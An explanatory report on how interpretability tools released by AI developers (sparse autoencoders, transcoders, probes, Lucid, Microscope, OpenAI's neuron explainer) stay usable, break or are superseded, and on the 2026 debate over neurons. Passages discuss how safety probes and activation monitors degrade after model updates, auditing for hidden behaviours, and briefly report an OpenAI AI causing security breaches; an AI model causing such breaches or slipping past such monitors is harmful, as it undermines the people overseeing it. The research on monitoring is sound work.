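# What happens to AI developers' interpretability tools after release

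## What developers release, and what it takes to keep it usable

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through dozens of layers of arithmetic and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its developer designs the training process, but that process sets the billions of numbers used in the arithmetic, so nobody specifies what a given layer is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out after training. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ such researchers and have published some of the tools those researchers built.

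Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list five hoped-for uses of interpretability in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying a model's internal mechanisms, predicting how it will act in untested situations, improving how it trains and runs, and extracting knowledge it has learned that people lack. They add that the field is still far from achieving most of these. Google DeepMind (2025) names more immediate goals for outside users of its tools, such as finding the causes of hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training).

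Much of the case for publishing interpretability tools rests on the computing power needed to make them. Some are themselves neural networks, and training a full set takes more computing power than most universities have. In *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind a set of tools for Google's open Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) hoped that training the tools once would spare other researchers from repeating the work, and expected them to support research "for years to come". Tools like these can become unavailable or fall out of use for reasons that have little to do with the science, for example because nobody pays for the server or because researchers move to a newer model.

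### Four kinds of release

The most familiar kind of release is code that trains a tool, runs it on a model or draws the results. A typical research script depends on a dozen libraries that other people write and keep changing, and on a particular model loading in a particular way. Lieberum and colleagues printed the exact instructions for loading Gemma 2 2B alongside one group of their trained networks. The instructions use TransformerLens, an independent library that gives researchers access to a model's internal numbers, with one setting switched on and two switched off to suit Gemma 2's design. If a later version of the library renamed one of those settings, the script would stop with an error. Changing what the setting did could be worse, because the script might run to the end and produce wrong numbers. Code therefore stays usable only if somebody updates it or the user can rebuild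 the old software environment.

Trained weights are numbers set during training and saved in a file. The file does not degrade, but a user also needs the model that the weights describe (often under a separate licence), software that reads the format, and a record of which layer the weights belong to. Much of this is in the short description that accompanies the download. The description for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* names the model, gives a few lines of code for loading the weights with SAELens, a library from outside Google, and lists one researcher's email address. One of its example sentences wrongly attributes the weights in one folder to a different and much smaller model, an error that is easy to correct if someone still maintains the page.

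Datasets take less work to keep usable. A list of prompts with human labels, or a collection of written descriptions of a model's neurons, needs only a host and a note on its format. How long it stays useful depends on the content, since labels on prompts remain true whichever model people study, but descriptions of neurons apply only to the model they describe. Raw activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer while processing an input, are an exception because of their size. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that activations for 8 billion tokens, taken from a single point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, fill about 100 tebibytes of disk. Few outside groups could download that much data.

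A hosted viewer is a website where people can browse a model's neurons, or the output of some other tool, without running code. It is the easiest kind of release to use but the hardest to maintain, because the operator has to pay for servers and storage for as long as the site is up. Users can keep a downloaded file after its host goes offline, but they lose access to a viewer when its site shuts down, unless the operator has also published the code and data behind it.

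Developers usually release several of these together. Google DeepMind's landing page for one recent release links to tutorial notebooks, a technical report, ten repositories of weights, and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a hosted viewer that an outside group runs. Different groups manage the services that host these parts, and any one part can stop working while the others still work.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

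The most important tool in what follows is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or patterns across many numbers, drawn from a large learned set. Researchers once hoped to interpret a network one neuron at a time, but Sharkey and colleagues recount that single neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model stores each concept as a direction, and that the activation for any one token is the sum of a few of these directions, which SAEs are meant to recover.

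Take an activation x, a list of n numbers. The SAE first computes how strongly each of its M learned directions is present:

f(x) = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of numbers with M rows and n columns. Each row gives a weighted sum of the numbers in x, which is the score for one direction, and b_enc adds a constant to each score. JumpReLU then compares each score with a threshold that the SAE has learned for that direction. Scores above the threshold stay the same, and all others become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.9 stays at 0.9 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0. Nearly all the entries of f(x) are zero.

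The second step rebuilds the activation from what is left:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a learned direction, stored as a list of n numbers. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the directions whose scores passed the threshold, each weighted by its score, plus a constant b_dec. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the concepts the model may or may not be using. A latent is active on a token when its entry in f(x) is above zero.

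Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active latents multiplied by a constant, λ. More active latents make the reconstruction more accurate but harder to interpret, so developers tend to publish several SAEs for the same place in the model. The SAEs Google describes range from 10–20 active latents per token to 60–150, out of a total of about 16,000 or more.

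Because that formula does not refer to meaning, latents are labeled after training. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes a description such as "legal language". Repeating the training can also produce a different set of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs trained on the same model and data, with only the random numbers at the start changed. In one case, with 131,000 latents on the open model Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their latents. The paper concluded that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up activations, not a full inventory of what the model uses. If a paper discusses latent number 4,127 of a published SAE, readers therefore need that exact file to remain available, because a new training run would probably produce a different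 latent 4,127 and might produce no equivalent at all.

### Transcoders, attribution graphs and linear probes

A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that imitates what a layer computes, whereas an SAE describes the contents of an activation at one point. Each layer of a language model contains a block, the MLP, that transforms each token's numbers separately. A transcoder has the same two steps as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, so its error term is ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the MLP's true output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also describes the skip transcoder, a variant that adds a direct linear path from input to output, so that the latents account only for the rest.

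An attribution graph shows which latents influenced other latents and the output on one prompt. Transcoders make such graphs feasible. Inside the original model, one component affects a later one through complicated non-linear arithmetic. McDougall and colleagues explain that if a researcher substitutes transcoders and holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, the direct link between two latents becomes linear. The influence of the first on the second is then the first latent's activity times a fixed weight, so the researcher can add such influences up and draw the large ones as arrows. A graph that follows a computation through the whole model needs a transcoder for every layer, code to compute the links, and a viewer to display them, and all of these parts have to keep working.

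A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as harmful intent. It computes a weighted sum, w · x + b, and classifies the property as present if the result is above a threshold. Researchers must choose the property in advance and collect labelled examples of it, whereas with an SAE they find directions first and interpret them afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues caution that a probe detects a correlation, so the model may not use the information the probe picks up. Probes are small and can be trained on little data. A probe for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, has 2,305 parameters. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related properties on at most 1,000 examples each.

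### Why trained weights belong to one model

An SAE is far larger than a probe. Gemma 2 2B has an activation width of 2,304, according to Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). In an SAE with 16,384 latents for this model, W_enc and W_dec each contain 16,384 × 2,304 = 37,748,736 numbers. The constants b_enc and the thresholds add 16,384 each, and b_dec adds 2,304. The total is 75,532,544 parameters for a single point in a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE of this size on activations from 4 billion tokens.

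Gemma 3 4B, part of Google's next generation of open models, has an activation width of 2,560, according to Google's software documentation page *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B*. Each row of the older SAE's W_enc has only 2,304 weights, one for each input number, so 256 numbers have no weight to multiply them. The calculation is undefined, and the software stops with an error. Cutting off the last 256 numbers would prevent the error, but the result would be meaningless because a number in one model's activation has no connection with the number at the same position in the other's.

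That last point is more fundamental, and it also applies to models of equal width. For example, the newer Gemma 4 E4B has the same width as Gemma 3 4B, 2,560, according to the documentation of fairseq2, a model library from Meta's research group. An SAE for Gemma 3 4B would therefore run on the newer model's activations without an error.

To see what can go wrong, suppose a model's activations each consist of two numbers, and that French text produces the activation (2, 0) while computer code produces (0, 2). An SAE for this model has two latents. The first has the direction (1, 0) and the label "French", and the second has the direction (0, 1) and the label "code". Both have a threshold of 0.5. On French text their scores are 2 and 0, so only the "French" latent is active, and the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which matches the original activation exactly.

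The developer then retrains the model from scratch. The new version is just as good at both tasks, but French text now produces (0, 2) and code produces (2, 0). Later layers have adapted to the swap, so the model's behaviour is the same. If the new model's activation for French text is fed to the old SAE, the scores are 0 and 2, so the "code" latent is active instead of the "French" one. The SAE runs without errors and still reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it labels French text as code.

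Smaller changes do partial damage. If retraining had turned the French direction by only 60 degrees, French text would give about (1, 1.73), and the SAE would detect some French but more code.

Real networks behave much like the toy example, where French and code are equally far apart before and after. Moschella and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained the same small image network several times from scratch, with a bottleneck of two numbers so that they could plot the results. The distances between images came out roughly the same each time, but the coordinates differed. For language models, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, give the same reason why a probe from one model won't work unchanged on another that was trained independently, even if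 both have the same width.

Updates to an existing model are a milder case, and the evidence on them is mixed. Duan trained probes on two open models, froze them, and tested them again after twelve kinds of update. Duan measured the probes by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, caused big drops in at most about 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, caused them in 43% to 54%. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the models but along a different direction.

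SAEs trained on a base model, which has learned only to continue text, often still work after that model is trained for chat. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, found that base-model SAEs worked nearly as well on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B as SAEs trained on those versions. The base-model SAEs failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights more than usual. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs transferred well on Gemma 2 9B. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports good transfer in a language model of a different design, at every layer tested except the deepest.

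Most of these tests measure reconstruction, though, and both the toy example and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) give reason for caution about that measure. The paper's experiments repeatedly retrained models on their own output, and SAEs from before the process fitted each generation worse than the last. Some further training of the old SAEs closed most of the gap in reconstruction. Yet classifiers that used only the few most informative latents still performed worse than before, while classifiers that used all the latents did not. Individual latents, which are what people look up in a viewer, had become less reliable signs of particular things.

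Some stale tools can be repaired. In a targeted test of 111 cases where a stale probe needed repair, Duan restored every probe by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without fresh labels. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved SAE weights between models of different sizes by learning a linear conversion from one model's activations to the other's. In the toy example, the conversion would swap the two numbers. Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of example texts instead of by coordinates. When moved to another model, their probes kept on average at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, though the transfer failed on some tasks and models. All three methods need someone with access to the new model's activations to do the work and check the result.

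### How a release ends

"Dead" is too loose a word for what happens to old releases. There are at least five separate conditions:

| Condition | What has changed | What a user finds |
|---|---|---|
| Unmaintained | Nobody fixes faults or answers questions | Often everything still runs |
| Broken | Something the release depends on has changed or gone | An error message, a blank page or wrong numbers |
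| Superseded by a new model | Researchers now study a model that the weights do not fit | The weights load and describe an older model |
| Superseded by a new method | Researchers prefer another technique, or have lost confidence in this one | The weights load and old results reproduce |
| Withdrawn | The developer has removed the files or closed the site | Nothing, unless somebody kept a copy |

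Some of these conditions make others more likely, but none implies another. Unmaintained code tends to break eventually because the libraries it depends on keep changing, yet a script can run for years after its last update. A library change can also suddenly break a well-maintained script. A successor doesn't have to replace the earlier tool, either. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation page now directs visitors to the tools for Gemma 3 but keeps the original set available for people who work with Gemma 2.

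Outsiders can fix some of these problems more easily than others. Anyone with the skill can repair broken code if the licence allows changes, and anyone can copy weights to a second host under a licence like Gemma Scope's, which permits redistribution with credit. A viewer that has shut down is harder to restore, because the data behind it may never have been public. When a new model has replaced the old one, maintaining the old files won't make the tool work on the new model, so somebody has to adapt the tool or train another.

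A developer can also lose confidence in a method without there being any fault in the release. It may move its researchers to other work without declaring the old work worthless or withdrawing anything. Given the same model and text, the published SAE still returns the same latents as it did on the day of release, but the developer doubts whether those latents are useful.

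## Lucid and OpenAI Microscope

Google researchers released Lucid, a code library, in 2018, and OpenAI released Microscope, a hosted viewer, in 2020. In those years, interpretability researchers mostly studied image-recognition networks, one neuron at a time. Several people worked on both tools, and Microscope displayed images generated with Lucid.

Lucid grew out of DeepDream, a 2015 Google program whose psychedelic images started a small art movement. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the library for the Google Brain team in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They complained that a readout such as "neuron 538 fired a little bit" means little even to experts. With a picture of what each neuron responds to, a researcher could say that a floppy-ear detector had fired, then check how much that raised the network's probability for "Labrador retriever". They also published notebooks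 (documents that mix text with runnable code) on Colab, a Google service that runs code in a browser, so readers could reproduce the pictures by clicking a button, without installing anything.

### How feature visualisation works

Lucid was mainly used for feature visualisation, which means generating an image that makes a chosen neuron as active as possible. Unlike training, this adjusts the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. The idea is nearly a decade older than Lucid, and Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* credits it to a researcher named Erhan.

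The program starts from random noise, runs it through the network and records the neuron's activation, a(x), where x is the list of pixel values. It then computes the gradient ∇a(x), which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel got brighter. Finally it changes every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

x_new = x + η ∇a(x)

The constant η sets the size of the step. Suppose an image has only two pixels, p and q, with brightness between 0 and 1, and a neuron computes 3p − q. A grey image, (0.5, 0.5), gives an activation of 1. The gradient is (3, −1), so a step with η = 0.1 produces (0.8, 0.4) and an activation of 2. After a few more steps, the image is a white pixel beside a black one, (1, 0), which gives the neuron its highest possible activation, 3. In a real network the gradient changes after each step, so the program recomputes it, often hundreds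 of times.

On a network trained on handwritten digits, this procedure drew lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for neurons in late ones. On larger networks, the plain version tends to produce fine static that activates the neuron but that people can't interpret. Later versions randomly shift, rotate or resize the image before each step, so only patterns that survive those changes build up. The resulting pictures are much clearer, but they depend partly on the chosen settings, a weakness that became important in 2026.

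### What OpenAI promised

In April 2020, OpenAI announced Microscope, a collection of pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision networks (nine, according to a figure further down the same announcement). According to InfoQ (2020), visitors could see three things for each network: feature visualisations, the real images that most strongly activated a neuron, and plots of how that neuron responded to families of synthetic images.

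Every neuron in Microscope had its own link. OpenAI gave the example of a claim that neuron 4c:447 in the image classifier InceptionV1 is a car detector, which the network builds from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains that "4c" is short for the layer "mixed4c". Someone reading the claim could open all three neurons and judge it within seconds. The links also identified the network a claim was about, which had been a source of confusion when five versions of InceptionV1 were in use.

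OpenAI justified Microscope by the computing time it would save others, as Google later did with Gemma Scope. The networks and the code were already public, but drawing every neuron could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, and OpenAI had now done that once for everybody. It invited others to reuse the pictures and planned to add models and techniques "in the coming months". The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) quoted the site's stated purpose of providing "persistent, shared" artefacts for long-term comparative study of the networks.

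OpenAI did expand the collection at least once, in 2021, when it added a version of CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

### What happened to Lucid

Lucid runs on TensorFlow, Google's software framework for neural networks. TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, changed how programs define and run computations, and Lucid's maintainers never converted the library to it. According to Lucid's introductory page, the library does not support TensorFlow 2, is maintained by volunteers who cannot offer much technical support, and is not an official Google product.

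After Colab switched to TensorFlow 2 by default, users could still restore version 1 by adding one line at the top of a notebook. Colab later dropped that option, and the notebooks stopped working where most people ran them, without any change to Lucid. Users can still rebuild the old environment on their own machines, with a matching old version of Python, but that takes much more work than running the notebooks in Colab, which had needed no setup.

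In January 2023 an outside contributor submitted code to convert Lucid to TensorFlow 2, which would also have made it work on Colab again. The maintainers never merged it, and it was still open when TensorFlow's GitHub account, which owns the repository, made the project read-only on 10 April 2024. Bugs that users reported from 2021 onward also remain on the repository's issue list. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to the code to February 2023. It also lists about 4,700 stars and 656 forks, so the project probably wasn't abandoned for lack of interest.

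A more likely reason is that Lucid's authors had changed employers. Olah was at Google when Lucid came out. By March 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described how neurons in InceptionV1 connect, the team was at OpenAI. OpenAI's Microscope announcement says that its staff helped to maintain Lucid, although the library was still in Google's account. Olah later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, and Nick Cammarata, who contributed to Microscope, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. No later employer had much reason to pay for repairs to a Google repository.

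### Lucent and other replacements

Outsiders had started on a replacement long before the repository closed. Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid to PyTorch, the framework most researchers now use, and called it Lucent. According to its project page, Lucent is not affiliated with Lucid or OpenAI's interpretability team, "although we would love to be!" Tom Lieberum says in *Welcome to Lucent's documentation!* that he wrote the documentation and did some of the later development. He was later first author of the Gemma Scope paper.

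The package index piwheels lists nine versions of Lucent, under the name *torch-lucent*, the first from May 2020 and the last from 1 May 2021. The documentation still describes the project as under active development. *PyTorch + Lucid = Lucent*, the page of a later copy, says that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer runs with Colab's default libraries, apparently because of updates to PyTorch and an image-processing library. The copy's developer hoped to fix that and simplify the code for teaching. The port thus worked with current software for only a few years longer than Lucid, then broke in the same way.

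The developer of another repaired copy of *Lucent* changed how the library measures one kind of target during optimisation, because the port's default did not match Lucid's. Anyone who had used the port with that default would have got images optimised for a slightly different objective, with no error message. *Luna*'s developers wrote it as a separate package for TensorFlow 2 because Lucid did not support that version. The technique was never at risk of being lost, since its update rule is one line of mathematics, but people who wanted to use it had to choose among several partial replacements with small differences.

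### Whether Microscope still works

OpenAI's announcement of Microscope was still online on the company's main website in August 2026, but the neuron visualizations were on a separate site that the announcement links to. It is unclear whether that site still works or, if not, when it stopped working.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) cites Microscope, but links to its announcement. That link could keep working for years after the last neuron page had disappeared, so the citation is little evidence that the pages are still online.

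If Microscope has gone, restoring it would be possible but awkward. Someone would first have to repair Lucid or settle for a port of it, and then generate the images again. Outsiders have done similar work on a smaller scale. Shin's *Feature Visualization*, for example, offers a browsable set of more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units. Even with new images, papers that linked to Microscope would still point to missing pages. Readers could still use the neuron numbers printed in those papers, because anyone with the right version of InceptionV1 can find 4c:447 without a website.

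### The return to InceptionV1

In an informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata questioned the best-known conclusions from this period. Much of the field had turned from single neurons to SAEs because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of them. Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the original evidence and that researchers can study most neurons directly, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.

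The most famous example was neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *推翻一切！* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 (Leiphone) reports that Cammarata's team re-examined it. They adjusted the optimisation to stay close to the way real images activate the network, and also generated the images that push the neuron furthest in the negative direction. They found that the neuron responds to V shapes, including pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat, and that round shapes have the opposite effect. On this reading, the old pictures were misleading because the training images contain so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the results.

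The second example came from *Zoom In*, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues showed a car feature spreading into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Leiphone's account adds that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera symmetrically, whether dogs or cars, and pass that signal on to both the dog and the car circuits. Cammarata also says that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of nobody who has published another.

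If both corrections are right, they remove two well-known arguments for superposition, but they do not show that it never happens. A third experiment tests the theory more directly. Leiphone reports that Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, this should have forced unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Instead, all ten neurons were readable and covered broader concepts. One covered curves and rings that ten separate detectors for different angles had covered before. This result counts against the theory, but it comes from a single early layer, where the concepts are simple shapes.

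InceptionV1's late layers had looked hopeless, with almost no interpretable neurons in the last one. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design. When he added architectural improvements that the field has since adopted, without changing the network's size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, although he argues that even there the worst neurons grow into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

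He calls this kind of growth recursive generalisation. In his clearest example, a language model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

For language models in general, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that treat the positive and negative sides of each neuron as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" have all changed, so the two figures can't be compared directly to measure progress. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend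 on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job.

### Replies to the essay

Reactions to the essay varied widely. Leiphone quotes roon, an OpenAI researcher, calling it an important moment in the history of science. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded the essay as little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because researchers could know what most individual neurons respond to without knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

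On 10 November Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. To test sparsity, they used a model in which each token passes through a few of many blocks, called experts. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

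inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that this result came from one model, and repeated the test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% allowance. Larger models did need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons they needed for each token went up, about twentyfold between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. A person trying to explain one prediction has to read neurons and not percentages, so by this measure the work gets harder as models grow.

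testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but went back to why people wanted interpretability in the first place, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tested. Descriptions that fit a neuron on familiar text may not meet that aim.

The most useful evidence from outside Goodfire came from Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in an open Llama model promoted the word "John" both when the prompt concerned John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when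 it concerned who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic to anyone who studies only its inputs, but it adds the same thing to the output in both cases.

Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches at detecting harmful text. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results support the claim that neurons are readable and useful, although simple classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text.

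OpenAI took an interest in Goodfire as well as the essay. *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (The Information, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches that summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Neither article describes a completed purchase. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

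### What the re-examination needed

Re-examining neuron 4e:55 required the original trained weights of InceptionV1, because a retrained copy would have had different neurons in different places. An SAE is useless on a new model for the same reasons. The original weights had survived in several places outside Google and OpenAI. Lucent's page, for example, shows how to load the trained network and draw neuron 476 of layer 4a in a few lines of code. The retraining experiments needed only the architecture and the ImageNet pictures.

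Microscope mattered less, because its feature visualisations used the older settings that Cammarata now blames for the confusion. Even a perfect copy would have included the misleading pictures. They would still be worth having, because readers could compare the old image of a neuron with the new one and judge whether the correction is fair. The real images that Microscope showed next to them are probably more reliable, since optimisation settings don't affect which real images activate a neuron most.

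The written record was more important. *Zoom In* named particular neurons and connections, so its claims about them could be proved wrong. But no release included the important fact that the team had seen only one circuit of the kind it presented as evidence for superposition. An outsider with everything released could have tested that circuit, but would not have known it was the team's only example.

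Shone and Dunlap point out that neurons need no extra training or labels, so a developer who studies single neurons has no add-on weights to publish or maintain. People still need somewhere to look up what each neuron does, and the atlas of neurons that Goodfire published with its paper will need a host, as Microscope did.

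## OpenAI's neuron explainer and Transformer Debugger

Between May 2023 and June 2024, OpenAI released three sets of tools for studying language models. The neuron explainer used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of an open model from 2019. Transformer Debugger helped people trace why the smallest version, GPT-2 small, produced a particular word. The last release was a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2 small, with a viewer. These tools relied on paid access to OpenAI's models and on files in its cloud storage, whereas Microscope was a collection of finished pictures. Some of the models and functions that the code called are no longer available, and the public code has changed little since 2024.

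### How the neuron explainer works

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400), far too many for people to examine one by one. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automatic procedure with three steps: explain, simulate and score.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the first step. OpenAI's team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to GPT-4 with the activation written beside every token. GPT-4 then briefly described what the neuron seemed to respond to.

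In the second step, GPT-4 receives only the description and some new text, and has to predict the neuron's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. Taking the single most likely number would waste information, because the model may be torn between several. The code therefore asks how probable the model considers each number k and computes the average:

s = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 10 × p(10)

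If the model gives 0 a probability of 50%, 5 a probability of 30% and 10 a probability of 20%, the predicted activation is 3.5. This calculation requires the model's token probabilities as well as the text it outputs, and that requirement later caused problems.

The score is the correlation between the true activations, a, and the predicted ones, s:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

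Here ā and s̄ are averages over the tokens. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. Predictions of 0, 4, 8 and 0 score 0.87, because the simulator wrongly predicted activity on the second token. Predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 0 score a perfect 1, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale.

Most explanations scored badly. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and described most of those neurons as not very interesting. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in deeper layers. They were also lower for larger models, which was discouraging because OpenAI hoped the method would eventually work on its largest ones.

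Correlation was itself a compromise. In course notes called *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe a stricter test, in which researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how far the model's output moves:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

If substituting the average changes the output by 0.10 and substituting the predictions changes it by 0.04, the score is 0.6. A good score means the description captures the behavior that affects the rest of the model. The test takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI's team mostly used correlation, which they had found tracked the stricter score reasonably well.

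The team also tried explaining directions instead of neurons. Starting from random directions in layer 10, they alternately wrote an explanation and adjusted the direction to fit it better. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure was designed to raise the score, which accounts for part of the gap. Still, the result gave people a reason to look for directions, as they do with SAEs.

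### What outsiders did with the explanations

OpenAI published its explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, along with the activations used to produce them. Outsiders could therefore check the work without paying to run GPT-4 again, and some of their results were unfavorable to the method.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each description as a prediction of when its neuron would be active. The top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scoring were active in only 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they should be. It also tested the neurons by intervening on them and found little or no evidence that they had the causal role their descriptions suggested. A neuron's label in the dataset is therefore best treated as a rough guess, even if its score is high.

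Lee, who was at a high school, and colleagues used the release to improve the method. OpenAI's original prompt listed every token with its activation and took 2,338 tokens on average. A simpler prompt, which gave the plain text followed by a list of the most activating words, took 959. When the cheaper GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the simpler prompt raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers also preferred its explanations when they rated them without knowing which prompt had produced them. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the differences between prompts were no longer statistically significant.

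They also used 19 "neuron puzzles" from OpenAI's release, which are artificial activation patterns with known answers that test how well a model writes explanations. Because the puzzles don't depend on GPT-2, they should stay useful for longer than the descriptions of GPT-2's neurons.

### Retired models and missing probabilities

The published explanations are files that can be used without GPT-4. Making and scoring new ones in the original way requires a suitable model on OpenAI's API, the paid service through which programs use its models.

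The original simulator saved money because it could score all 64 tokens of an excerpt in one request. Its prompt contained the whole passage, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. The code set the API to generate no text and to return the 15 most likely tokens at every position in the prompt. It then kept only the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

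By October 2023 this no longer worked with GPT-4 for outside users. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as the simulator because the API did not provide its token probabilities, so they switched to GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. OpenAI also told API customers, at short notice, that they would no longer be able to get probabilities for text they had supplied. In a comment in one version of its simulator code, OpenAI acknowledges the problem with chat models and describes a method that needs no probabilities as work in progress. The code also included a slower routine that sends a separate request for each token, but that too needs a model that returns probabilities.

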